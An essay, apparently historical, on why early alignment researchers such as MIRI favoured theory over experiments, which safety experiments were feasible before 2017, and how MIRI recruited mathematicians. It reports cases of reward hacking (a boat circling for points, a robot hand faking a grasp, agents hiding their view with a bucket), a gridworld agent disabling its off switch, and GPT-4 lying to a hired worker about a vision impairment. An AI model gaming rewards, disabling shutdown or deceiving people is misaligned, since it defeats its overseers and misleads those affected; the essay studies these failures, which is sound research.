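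Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A very intelligent program could likewise report which action would best achieve a goal and leave people to decide what to do. People could also use it to try out a set of goals safely before giving them to a machine that acts by itself. At the 2013 meeting he argued that many of the hardest problems would be easier to solve later, with tools like this. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast to leave time for that, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build a tool that was both extremely helpful for these problems and safe. People may also be unable to check a plan they could never have thought of.

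Karnofsky agreed with MIRI that the machines that mattered did not exist yet, and concluded that most of the work should wait. He did not think MIRI should have been experimenting on the learning systems of 2012 to find out how a superintelligent machine would behave. So the absence of advanced machines does not by itself explain why anyone did theory. MIRI also had to believe that the problem was too urgent to leave until later and that early theory would still apply.

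### Would the theory fit the machines?

When Soares posted his essay on LessWrong as So8res (2015), several readers doubted that assuming unlimited computing power was a good place to start. Jacob Cannell argued that modern machine learning was a field of approximations, like computer graphics, where people judge a technique by trying it. He asked why researchers could not test safety early, on a population of childlike machines, and keep the safest designs as the machines became more intelligent. But he granted that "we can't really experiment with AGI [artificial general intelligence] just yet", and that theory would be useful if it could lead practice.

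Soares replied that builders of expert systems, hand-written collections of rules popular in the 1970s, could have defended their work the same way and would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others later worked out how to represent uncertain causes and effects with probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised rules obsolete. Cannell answered that this had happened in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most areas expert systems had survived for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

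Kaj Sotala had a more specific criticism. A computer with unlimited power can describe everything in terms of basic particles, so its programmer has to work out how it will still identify a diamond when its model of physics changes. A real machine would have to keep several descriptions and switch between them, using the most detailed one only when it was worth the extra computing time. Sotala thought experimental machine learning was the best way to find out how to keep the concept of carbon connected across those descriptions. If he was right, Soares's method had made the problem look more theoretical than it was.

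The history of image recognition also gave reasons for doubt. In the 1980s many researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on its geometry. The big improvement in 2012 came from a large network trained on a large collection of labelled pictures, and the theory of why such networks do so well lagged behind. This was clear by 2015. MIRI could reply that it was trying to make machines safe, and that trial and error can produce a capable machine without giving anyone good reason to trust it. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded that applications often come before theory, but they argued that this order was too dangerous for a superintelligent machine.

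That reply works only if the theory applies to the machine that somebody builds. AIXI, the brute-force method for maximising reward on which Soares based his box example, had existed since 2000, but engineers had made little use of it to design practical systems or find their faults, perhaps because it mostly combined ideas they already had. But a finished theory of ideal reasoning might be just as remote from a trained network. Critics of MIRI could also propose training machines on human examples and judgements, watching for failures while the machines were still weak, and developing theory where those failures showed it was needed. This approach would miss any failure that appears only in very capable machines, the ones MIRI feared most.

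An exchange in March 2016 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, showed more clearly what divided the two sides. Yudkowsky's correspondent proposed treating alignment problems as problems for learning systems, and said that which ones would be hard was then an empirical question. The correspondent added that hand-written methods had a poor record compared with learned ones. Yudkowsky (2016) doubted that anyone could settle the question before the "mission-critical stage". The correspondent could respond to failures in simple systems by saying that more capable ones would do better, while Yudkowsky could respond to successes by saying that the test had been too similar to the training. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

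Yudkowsky accepted that people could run the tests and doubted only that the results would change anyone's mind. But theory faced the same difficulty, because nobody could find out before the mission-critical stage whether a theorem about ideal reasoners described the machines that mattered. MIRI did not treat that as a reason to stop proving theorems.

### What the arguments imply about the machines

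People at MIRI recommended theory even though they knew of many existing learning systems, so these documents do not fit the strong era claim that there was nothing to experiment on. Soares knew about deep learning, admired it, and mentioned researchers who were building tools to look inside neural networks. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about the 2014 document, reported that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use a well-understood learned vision system as part of a safe machine. He worried about running the algorithms of the time on a computer the size of the moon.

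The weak era claim fits much better. Nearly every step of the argument depends on the difference between existing machines and smarter-than-human ones. Without that difference, good test results would have been much more reassuring, and researchers could have studied the machine itself instead of an idealised version.

Soares and Fallenstein said that part of the work had to wait for practical smarter-than-human systems. Taken literally, this means that progress on weaker systems, such as programs that play Atari games, should have made no difference to that part. Yet by 2016 MIRI had a second agenda, on machine learning, and Taylor et al. (2016) listed eight research areas for it, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. Either the people at MIRI had come to think that advanced AI might resemble existing systems more than they had expected, or the absence of smarter-than-human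 machines had never been the whole reason for working on theory.

At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei, who came from university science, had more faith in statistical methods than Yudkowsky, who had built up MIRI and the community around it. Everyone there was looking at the same machines, so the era alone cannot explain their disagreement. But five people are too few to show whether training, temperament or years spent at MIRI made the difference. The three guests were also not complete outsiders, since MIRI described them all as members of the effective altruism community.

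### Could the reasons have been rationalisations?

Suppose MIRI's researchers did theory because they liked it and found their reasons afterwards. One sign would be a conclusion that stayed the same while the arguments for it changed. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four separate arguments for the main part of MIRI's programme:

| Argument | What the research would achieve |
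|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some help with AI safety, though perhaps less than other research |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about minds and agency, without which alignment is hopeless |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned machine from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced machine will do, however people built it |

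Rice and Manheim note that supporters sometimes used several of these arguments or left it unclear which they meant, so the main reason for the work is uncertain. The reason affects whether experiments could have tested the theory. A theory that could predict any machine should work on the neural networks of 2015, so its supporters could have tested it on them, while a theory for building one special machine from the ground up would not have to apply to those networks. People who are vague about which theory they want can avoid the question of testing, but people also often have several honest reasons for what they do.

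Another sign of rationalisation would be a double standard. MIRI asked whether experiments on weak machines would carry over to strong ones, but worried less about whether proofs about ideal machines would carry over to real ones. Only mathematical problems met its standard for tractability. This is the best evidence of rationalisation in the documents, though a sincere belief that theory is more general would produce the same pattern. Kolmogorov's theory of probability, for example, did turn out to apply to machines nobody had imagined when he developed it.

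The order of events is less helpful for judging whether the stated reasons were rationalisations. MIRI made mathematics its main work in 2013 and published its full case for doing so in 2014 and 2015. A group that rationalised its choice would publish its reasons afterwards, but so would a group that was too busy to write them up before acting on them. Letters or minutes from 2012 would be more informative, especially if they recorded someone proposing an experiment and being turned down because it sounded dull. Soares's remark that MIRI selected researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science is also inconclusive, because the programme itself required those skills.

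Muehlhauser's decision is the clearest example of one that a taste for proofs does not explain. He had favoured strategy research before he changed his mind, and MIRI published his less lofty reasons for doing so. The best test of whether such a taste explains the mathematicians' choices is whether they took up experiments as existing systems came to resemble advanced AI, or found a new reason to carry on with proofs.

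## Which safety experiments were possible before 2017

From the 1990s onwards, people in machine learning and neighbouring fields ran experiments on several of the problems that worried MIRI, though few of them were thinking about superintelligence. The strong era claim, that early alignment researchers had nothing to experiment on, is therefore false. The weak claim, that such experiments would have revealed little about advanced AI, is harder to judge. It depends on what each experiment showed and how much of that still held once machines became more capable.

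### Programs that exploited loopholes

Many of the early results come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. When the real goal takes a long time to reach, programmers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used shaping to teach a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

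The following year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are harmless. The programmer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays the program for the change in potential on each move:

extra reward = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s′* is the next situation and γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding 10 metres closer earns 10 points and riding back loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. If riding back loses no points, every circle earns 10. DeepMind (2020) explained that shaping rewards without this form can change which behaviour is best.

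This was a small version of the paperclip problem, and it came 15 years before MIRI began its mathematical programme. Theory and experiment both helped researchers understand it.

A stranger failure came from an attempt to evolve electronic circuits, described in Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. A computer wired ten transistors together in many different ways, then kept and recombined the arrangements that scored best. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell also had to reward any strong output, even noise.

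Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. They used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test to score well. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

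People at MIRI knew about this experiment. In his 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares pointed out that anyone who tested the circuits on a simulated board, without radio waves, would have missed the problem. He concluded that people need to both understand how a search process works and test it before they trust it. He added that if simple genetic search causes such trouble, smarter-than-human search will cause much more.

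That last step is hard to reconcile with the weak era claim. Soares used a ten-transistor circuit as evidence about superintelligence, so he evidently thought a small experiment could reveal something about advanced AI. Bird and Layzell found the radio by building circuits and connecting them to an oscilloscope; nobody had deduced it from a theory of search.

Similar stories were common but hard to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers mostly shared them informally, and mentions a six-legged robot from 2015 that flipped upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathered many such cases through a call for anecdotes sent to mailing lists. An alignment researcher could have done the same in 2008 with almost no computing power.

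### Learning what people want

Loopholes like these arise because a programmer has to write the reward down. In 2000 Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program instead watches someone perform a task and infers what reward would make that behaviour sensible. Behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The programmer therefore has to add assumptions about what people want and how well they pursue it.

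MIRI's example of the chess player who blunders concerns this kind of inference. Researchers could have studied a simple version of it in the 2000s by showing a program a weak player's moves and seeing what goal it inferred. The method also worked on real machines, and by 2010 Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng had used demonstrations to teach a helicopter aerobatics.

Demonstrations don't help when nobody can perform the task. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system, from 2009, learned instead from people's feedback on its behaviour. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method that learned from people's preferences between different behaviours. Both closely resemble the method Christiano and colleagues used in their 2017 Atari experiment, but by their account the earlier work was more limited. TAMER's tasks were simple enough to learn quickly. Akrour's experiments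 of 2012 and 2014 used small worlds or systems with four degrees of freedom, and the programmers chose by hand which features of the behaviour could count towards the reward.

The hand-picked features matter a good deal for the weak claim. If the features are speed and height, the program can only learn from people's preferences how much weight to give each. A person who cares about something else, such as grace, cannot teach it to the program with any number of comparisons. These experiments therefore left out a large part of what worried MIRI, which was how a machine would come to represent what people want.

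Adversarial examples came later because they depended on newer systems. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Large image networks had only become impressive the year before, so nobody could have discovered this about them much earlier, although computer security researchers were already studying attacks on simpler learning programs by 2010.

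The result was a new fact about how trained networks fail, and researchers found it by examining one. It mattered for alignment because a network might also learn the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that a learned reward could be far too high for some unusual inputs, and a program searching for high reward would tend to seek out those inputs.

### Five problems "ready for experimentation today"

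In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to direct attention to problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They illustrated five of these with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposed experiments for each.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Have a program move a block past vases in random places, without telling it to avoid them |
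| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes so that it sees no mess | Give a program a way to distort its own view of the world |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's belongings because it cannot keep asking | Train a program to balance a pole, showing it the reward in only 10% of attempts |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with disasters that a careful program could foresee |
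| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Train a speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent is confusing it |

Most of these experiments did not need the machines of 2016. For example, Christiano and colleagues say pole balancing is about as complex as the tasks in earlier work on learning from human feedback. The speech experiment needed a state-of-the-art system, but researchers could have tested whether older speech recognisers could detect their own errors.

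Amodei and colleagues gave a partial explanation of why so few people had studied these problems. Side effects are much more likely in a complex environment, and a program may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. In the simple systems of the time, such problems might not occur, or programmers could fix them as they went along. This is a version of the weak era claim, and it is somewhat more credible because the people making it were arguing for experiments.

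The amount of earlier experimental work varied a lot between problems. Safe exploration already had a large literature, including tests on autonomous helicopters and simulated Mars rovers. This work had an obvious practical use, since a helicopter can crash while it learns. By contrast, Amodei and colleagues described work on reward hacking as predominantly theoretical, and thought that experiments might make it clearer and more relevant. Programs had been exploiting their rewards since at least 1998, so a lack of examples cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that engineers treated each case as a bug to fix, while the people who saw a general problem were mostly theorists.

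Six months later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a good example that OpenAI had found by accident, in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

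Nobody could have trained this program in 2006, because it depended on deep reinforcement learning. But Randløv and Alstrøm had made the same mistake with their bicycle 18 years earlier. The boat race added evidence that the problem persisted in more capable systems, and that experienced researchers could still fail to foresee it.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

One remedy that Clark and Amodei suggested was to let people judge the program's behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues published such a method in June 2017. It uses two neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other predicts how much reward each action deserves. Three processes run at the same time:

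1. The first network acts in a game or simulation and learns to get as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The second network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the second network predicts for two clips. The method assumes that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

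*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first clip is ahead by 2 points, it is 88%. Since people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 88% to 84%. Training makes the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Unlike in Akrour's work, programmers do not have to specify which features the network uses.

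On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the program to do nearly as well as one that received the true reward. The comparisons took three to five seconds each, so a person could finish them in under an hour. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the program learned something in most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. It did better in the driving game Enduro than a comparable program that received the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

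In the most impressive result, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They could recognise a good backflip but did not know how to write a formula that would reward one.

The method also failed in informative ways. In a test where a computer stood in for the human judges and all the comparisons came from the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Soares and Fallenstein had worried in 2014 that a machine might learn to produce the appearance of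 what people wanted, and the robot hand did so in a way anyone could see.

Training on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost around $25, plus about $36 for five hours of human judgement at the US minimum wage, so cost was not an obstacle. But the learning algorithms dated from 2015 and 2016, the Atari software from 2013 and the robot simulator from 2012, so the full experiment was possible perhaps a year or two earlier, but not five.

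The era made a real difference to what this kind of experiment could teach. A simpler version was possible by 2012, and Akrour's group built one. It could show that a program can learn from comparisons, but not that a neural network can learn a goal nobody knows how to specify, or that the network would exploit the blind spots of the people judging it.

### Eight problems on a small grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) instead made the experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* as simple as possible. They built worlds of at most 10 by 10 squares, each illustrating one of eight safety problems. A program moves one square at a time, usually losing a point per move and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. The program can see this reward, but it can't see a second score that the researchers use to measure what they really want.

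In one world, a square on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of switching the program off, which leaves it stuck there until the attempt ends after 100 moves. A button elsewhere disables the off switch. Suppose the direct route takes 8 moves and the detour to the button makes it 13 (both numbers are invented). The average rewards are then:

- direct route: ½ × (50 − 8) + ½ × (−100) = −29
- by way of the button: 50 − 13 = 37

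A program that maximises reward should therefore press the button, although its designers would rather it left the off switch alone.

Leike's team trained two recent learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million moves in each world. A2C learned to disable the switch. Rainbow ignored it, because it judges each action by what the best later actions would bring, even if something prevents it from taking them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted in an earlier theorem that programs like this would be indifferent to interruption. The prediction held only after Leike's team made a small change to how the program recorded interrupted moves, a detail that someone who had only read the theorem could easily have got wrong.

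In four other worlds, both programs got high rewards while doing badly on the hidden score. They took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent, and pushed a box out of their way without regard to whether they could move it back. In a copy of the boat race, they moved back and forth over one square instead of going round the track. When their job was to water tomatoes, they put a bucket over their heads that made every tomato look watered. In the remaining worlds, the hidden score is the same as the reward, and the difficulty is earning it. In one, the researchers moved a bridge over a lake of lava by one square after training. Both programs then scored very badly and behaved erratically, for example by running straight at the lava.

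These experiments needed very little computing power. The networks had two layers of 100 units, which was more than the task required. Tabular Q-learning, an older method from around 1990, keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. For a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, the table holds 400 numbers, or a few times as many if objects can move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes safety experiments that used this method on similar grids and ran on an ordinary desktop computer. A student could have run most of the gridworlds in 2007, and probably in 1997.

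In 2007, no one had clearly stated the problems. Armstrong was asking for help with the mathematics of reduced impact in 2012, and he and Orseau published their theorem about interruption in 2016. Theorists had to work out what was worth testing before anyone could build these gridworlds, and some of them helped to build them. Leike's team developed the absent supervisor world with Max Harms and others at MIRI. Early theory therefore deserves some credit, but the order of events does not explain why the theorists waited so long to try their ideas in gridworlds.

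Early alignment researchers may have expected to learn little from such experiments. In 2011 Mark Ring and Orseau had already shown that any reinforcement learner is vulnerable to something like the bucket, so it was not much of a surprise when one put a bucket on its head. Leike and colleagues said they expected the failures on problems with a hidden score, because neither program had any means of dealing with those problems. They also warned that such simple worlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity. They considered the gridworlds a minimal check, because a method that fails there is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. Such a check can rule out bad ideas, but passing it would be very little evidence that a method is safe for a superintelligent machine.

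### What remains of the strong claim

The strong claim that early alignment researchers worked too soon to run safety experiments is false. Researchers could study misspecified rewards by 1998 and learning from people by 2009, and the small experiments of 2017 would have run on much older computers.

Experiments used to take more time and skill. Christiano and colleagues could use ready-made games and a physics simulator, along with standard software for training networks. Someone at MIRI in 2008 would have had to build much of this or use much simpler tasks. In such a small group, whether an experiment took a week or a year could decide whether anyone tried it. But the gridworlds show that some informative experiments needed almost none of these tools.

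### The case for the weak claim

The best statement of the weak claim comes from people who favour experiments. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company explained why it thought safety researchers needed access to the largest models. It gave four direct reasons:

- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which relies on a model's own feedback instead of some of the human feedback. Another is debate, in which models argue for opposing answers.
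- Researchers need to know how methods and problems change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic builds and sells such models, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is still good. A program that consists of 400 numbers in a table can't deceive anybody, because it has no representation of people. If the main danger is deception by a capable machine, experiments on the gridworlds of 2007 could not have shown what that deception looks like.

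More recent evidence gives this some support. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of learning systems behaving in ways their designers had not expected, and concluded in 2026 that models trained on internet-scale data can make old failures worse. In one case, researchers used a language model's judgement of what looks like progress to train a program to play the dungeon game NetHack. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The program instead stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters appear to change shape at random. When a monster next to the program looked like the Oracle, the game's software counted the task as complete. This gave the program an apparent success rate of 40%, which was unprecedented.

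This loophole had always been there, but earlier programs had not found it. The researchers suspected that guidance from the language model made their program explore more widely. If so, tests on the earlier programs would have made the task look safe to use when it was not. Yudkowsky's worry about drawing from a different barrel was much the same.

Another experiment had no real counterpart before language models. When researchers tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, it had to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers suggested hiring a person online to solve it, and passed messages between the two. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had arranged most of the situation, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. Studying this required a system that could hold a conversation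 and work out what the other person would believe.

### What small experiments could still teach

The NetHack case also counts against the weak claim because the failure was familiar. The program distorted its own perceptions and collected the reward, as the gridworld programs did with their bucket. The details were unpredictable, but a researcher who had seen the bicycle, radio and bucket cases would have known to check whether the Oracle was really there. Small experiments revealed a type of failure that persisted as systems improved, though they could not show how often it would happen or how much harm it would do.

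Methods from early experiments also carried over to later work. Anthropic wrote that Constitutional AI and several of its other projects would have been impossible without earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues had scaled up in 2017. Their algorithm followed Akrour's basic approach. Akrour's work on systems with four degrees of freedom was therefore a precursor of methods for training large language models, regardless of how much it revealed about how those models would behave. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2012, and many experiments from the same years probably had no such influence.

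The weak claim is therefore about half right. Before 2017, researchers could use experiments to identify general kinds of failure and begin to develop remedies, but not to learn how a system that understands people would behave. Researchers who cared only about the latter had good reason to think that experiments would not help much.

The weak claim still doesn't explain why a researcher who accepted it would turn to theory. Anthropic accepted that the most serious problems might appear only in very capable systems, and concluded that researchers should get as close to those systems as they could. It warned that armchair reasoning could easily lead people to focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. No such systems existed in 2010, so a researcher could just as reasonably do theory, run small experiments or, as Karnofsky advised, wait.

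## Who entered the field and how they were chosen

Early researchers' tastes and training may have influenced whether they worked on theory, ran small experiments or waited. Most of the evidence about recruitment concerns MIRI, which publicly discussed whom it wanted to hire.

The selection explanation covers two processes. People who like theory may come forward while others stay away (self-selection), or an employer may pick the theorists from a mixed group of candidates. In the second case, the employer's preference for theorists also needs explaining.

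### What MIRI wanted

Yudkowsky asked for extraordinary ability from early on. He wrote a guide called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" (a seed AI is a program meant to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people). One LessWrong reader remembered it as giving the impression that anyone short of genius should only donate. The reader later admitted this was an interpretation and that the guide probably did not mention IQ.

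A commenter on LessWrong suggested recruiting from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA (the US military's research agency). Yudkowsky replied that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted people from the international olympiads in mathematics and programming, other young stars, and some older ones with experience. He thought nobody could write a job advertisement for the work, because the professional skills it needed did not exist yet, so he looked for talented people who learned fast. A doctoral student who had been to the programming olympiad doubted that this approach would find good researchers. In the student's experience, solving small problems quickly was quite different from building up a body of work or predicting which line of research would succeed.

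*Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, June 2012) described what MIRI would need in a team that could build a safe and beneficial AI.

| Quality | Muehlhauser's reason |
|---|---|
| Mathematical skill, probably at the level of an olympiad medallist | The team would have to invent a lot of new mathematics |
| Trustworthiness | Much of the work could be dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety |
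| Altruism | The fate of humanity might be in the team's hands |
| Determination | The problem is very difficult |
| Commitment to reducing AI risk | A hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire members away, along with what they knew |
| Unusual rationality | The team had to avoid philosophical confusion and work well together |

He did not ask for experience building or testing learning systems, even though he expected the team to work mostly on designing AI systems rather than on the theory of what would make them friendly.

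Several readers objected to the emphasis on olympiads. One had won a medal in another science olympiad, found the questions fairly easy, and reported that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". Another thought that many people who do well in competitions credit luck, and so might not answer an appeal for exceptional talent. When someone suggested that the institute liked medallists because Paul Christiano was one, the reply was "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul" (IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad).

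Christiano's career shows why mathematical ability is a poor guide to the kind of research someone likes. He had a silver medal and was a research associate of the institute in 2012. The following year he was developing a probabilistic treatment of mathematical truth from one of its workshops, and in 2017 he was the first author of the Atari experiment. He was just the kind of mathematician MIRI wanted, and he took up experiments within a few years. His case alone can't show how common this was, but the selection explanation depends on what researchers liked doing, and MIRI's criteria mostly measured ability.

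Soares said in 2015 that MIRI selected researchers for "proficiency in mathematics and computer science." This is weak evidence that MIRI preferred theorists, because he was contrasting its researchers with experts in forecasting and politics, and an experimental computer scientist would have met his standard just as well as a logician would.

MIRI's 2013 list of recommended courses for would-be researchers included logic and probability, along with machine learning, algorithms, functional programming, numerical analysis and parallel computing. Soares then replaced it with a guide that dropped the last five subjects. He explained that the earlier list covered anything that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while his covered only what people needed to understand MIRI's current research. When readers complained that the guide had no textbook on AI, he said that knowing what modern AI could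 do was useful but not necessary. He later added an AI textbook near the end of the guide.

The old list dated from before MIRI had settled on its technical problems, and the narrower one came afterwards, as one would expect if the programme determined the qualifications. If MIRI had simply preferred people with no interest in machine learning, it would have had no reason to recommend the subject in 2013.

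### Finding young mathematicians

MIRI actively sought out recruits. According to one LessWrong commenter, Yudkowsky had spent several years on blogging and a book about rationality partly to recruit a research team. Muehlhauser described the rest of the recruiting effort in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012). He wanted young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers, and were better at inventing mathematics. When a reader asked whether he would turn away Edward Witten, the mathematical physicist, who was then 60, Muehlhauser said he obviously would not.

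He considered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, one of the institute's best recruiting tools, because a surprising number of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. He planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and send them to leading departments. The institute was also working on SPARC, a free summer programme on rationality for secondary-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, at a cost of roughly $30,000. There would be no classes on AI risk, but the students would meet people from the institute. The organisers relied heavily on competition results to choose students, and recruited them mostly by writing to them directly.

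Muehlhauser also suggested sending someone to the mathematical olympiad and to TopCoder's programming contest for secondary-school students. People who win programming contests write working code, but they usually solve well-defined puzzles and do not need to find out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

Muehlhauser proposed publishing a list of open problems in Friendly AI. He hoped that even mathematicians who did not care about AI risk would think, "look at these sexy, interesting problems I could work on!" He was trying to recruit people through their taste for theory, which could have worked on someone with no opinion about whether experiments were useful. An interesting list of experiments might have attracted different people, but he did not propose one.

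He did not expect to find many people who already had all six of the qualities he wanted, and thought the number on Earth might be close to zero. The institute would therefore have to create them:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Teach them about AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of these.
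5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

Muehlhauser began with mathematical ability because he thought it was the quality that training could change least. Recruits would bring that ability with them and acquire their views about AI afterwards, through socialisation. If the plan worked, anyone who later surveyed the team would find that mathematical ability and belief in MIRI's approach went together, although they had different causes.

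### Workshops and a long trial period

By 2013 MIRI relied mainly on workshops, where invited mathematicians and computer scientists spent several days on its problems. In MIRI's transcript of the strategy meeting that October, Yudkowsky said his tactics were to hold research workshops and leave community-building to the Center for Applied Rationality where possible. Karnofsky asked whether the institute was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky said he was trying to gather people who would do the research themselves, not people who would influence others. Muehlhauser also invited workshop participants to a reading group on a draft of *Superintelligence*, because he wanted people that capable to think about strategy too.

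The later hiring process gave people plenty of time to find out whether they liked the work. MIRI offered its research guide partly to help people gain the skills to qualify for a workshop. Independent groups around the world could hold their own workshops at MIRI's expense, and anyone could contribute a result to its online research forum. After the research team had doubled, a staff member explained that people usually started by working on the kind of problems MIRI studied and noticing that they enjoyed them. They usually attended one of MIRI's own workshops next, and those who did well might then work part-time as contractors and eventually join the staff. Every new researcher went through some stage of this kind.

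A process like this selects for taste even if nobody intends it to. Someone who finds self-reference dull is unlikely to spend months of evenings on it in the hope of a job, so experimentalists would usually have dropped out before MIRI had to reject them. Those who remain have shown that they will work on abstract problems for little or no money, which is a sensible thing for a small institute to look for.

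MIRI did not require academic credentials, though advancing in an academic career helped because it taught people more mathematics. Someone at MIRI described the research as closer to theory-heavy computer science than to what most mathematicians do, and said the main requirement was a background in computer science with an unusually strong focus on logic.

Very few people were selected. In a public question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) listed the researchers it had added: Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares in 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant in 2015. Two more had agreed to join.

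In the same session, Taylor described the ideal researcher as someone who can think about "thorny philosophical problems" and turn parts of them into mathematics. Soares added that this person should also have a view of how to solve the whole alignment problem and use it to choose research topics, rather than just working on whatever looks interesting.

### Why people came and why others stayed away

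People who replied to the recruiting posts sometimes mentioned their tastes. One 20-year-old university student told Muehlhauser that they were good at mathematics, already convinced about AI risk and eager to become a researcher. The student particularly liked pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, and asked which textbooks to read. Another reader had been about to post almost the same question. Since the student had those tastes before working in the field, this looks like selection, though the student had been reading LessWrong and might have picked up some of that enthusiasm there.

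At least one person came to MIRI looking for theory before it had a theoretical programme, and left because there was not enough of it. This early research associate recalled many years later having joined "in the hope of doing decision theory math". The associate found less of the right kind of mathematics than expected, struggled to keep up with the many emails about saving the world while working at Google, and left within the year. The institute still had its old name then, and did not make mathematical research its main work until 2013.

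The same person could presumably have programmed an experiment, since Google employs people to write software. In a recent discussion of whether agent foundations had been worthwhile, someone who took it up very early described it as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, without much connection to the AI companies now build. Hindsight may have shaped recollections like these, but people have little reason to invent enjoyment as a motive, since it is less flattering than wanting to save the world.

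Yudkowsky, who founded the programme, was different. He told an interviewer that he wanted to spend at least a year studying mathematics because of "a sense of inadequacy". He did not expect the problems to need very deep mathematics, but he thought they needed more than he knew. His training therefore does not explain why he chose mathematics. He may still have liked abstract reasoning, and his essays strongly suggest that he did.

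Less is known about the people who stayed away, although a few said so publicly. One reader of Soares's research guide described himself as a "basement AGI hacker" who was writing code for an intelligent machine in his spare time. He had followed MIRI's work and thought it was of no value to him. He wanted MIRI to study designs that people could build alongside its theoretical work, so that each could guide the other. Soares answered that MIRI was still trying to define the goal and, with only three researchers, could not try every approach at once.

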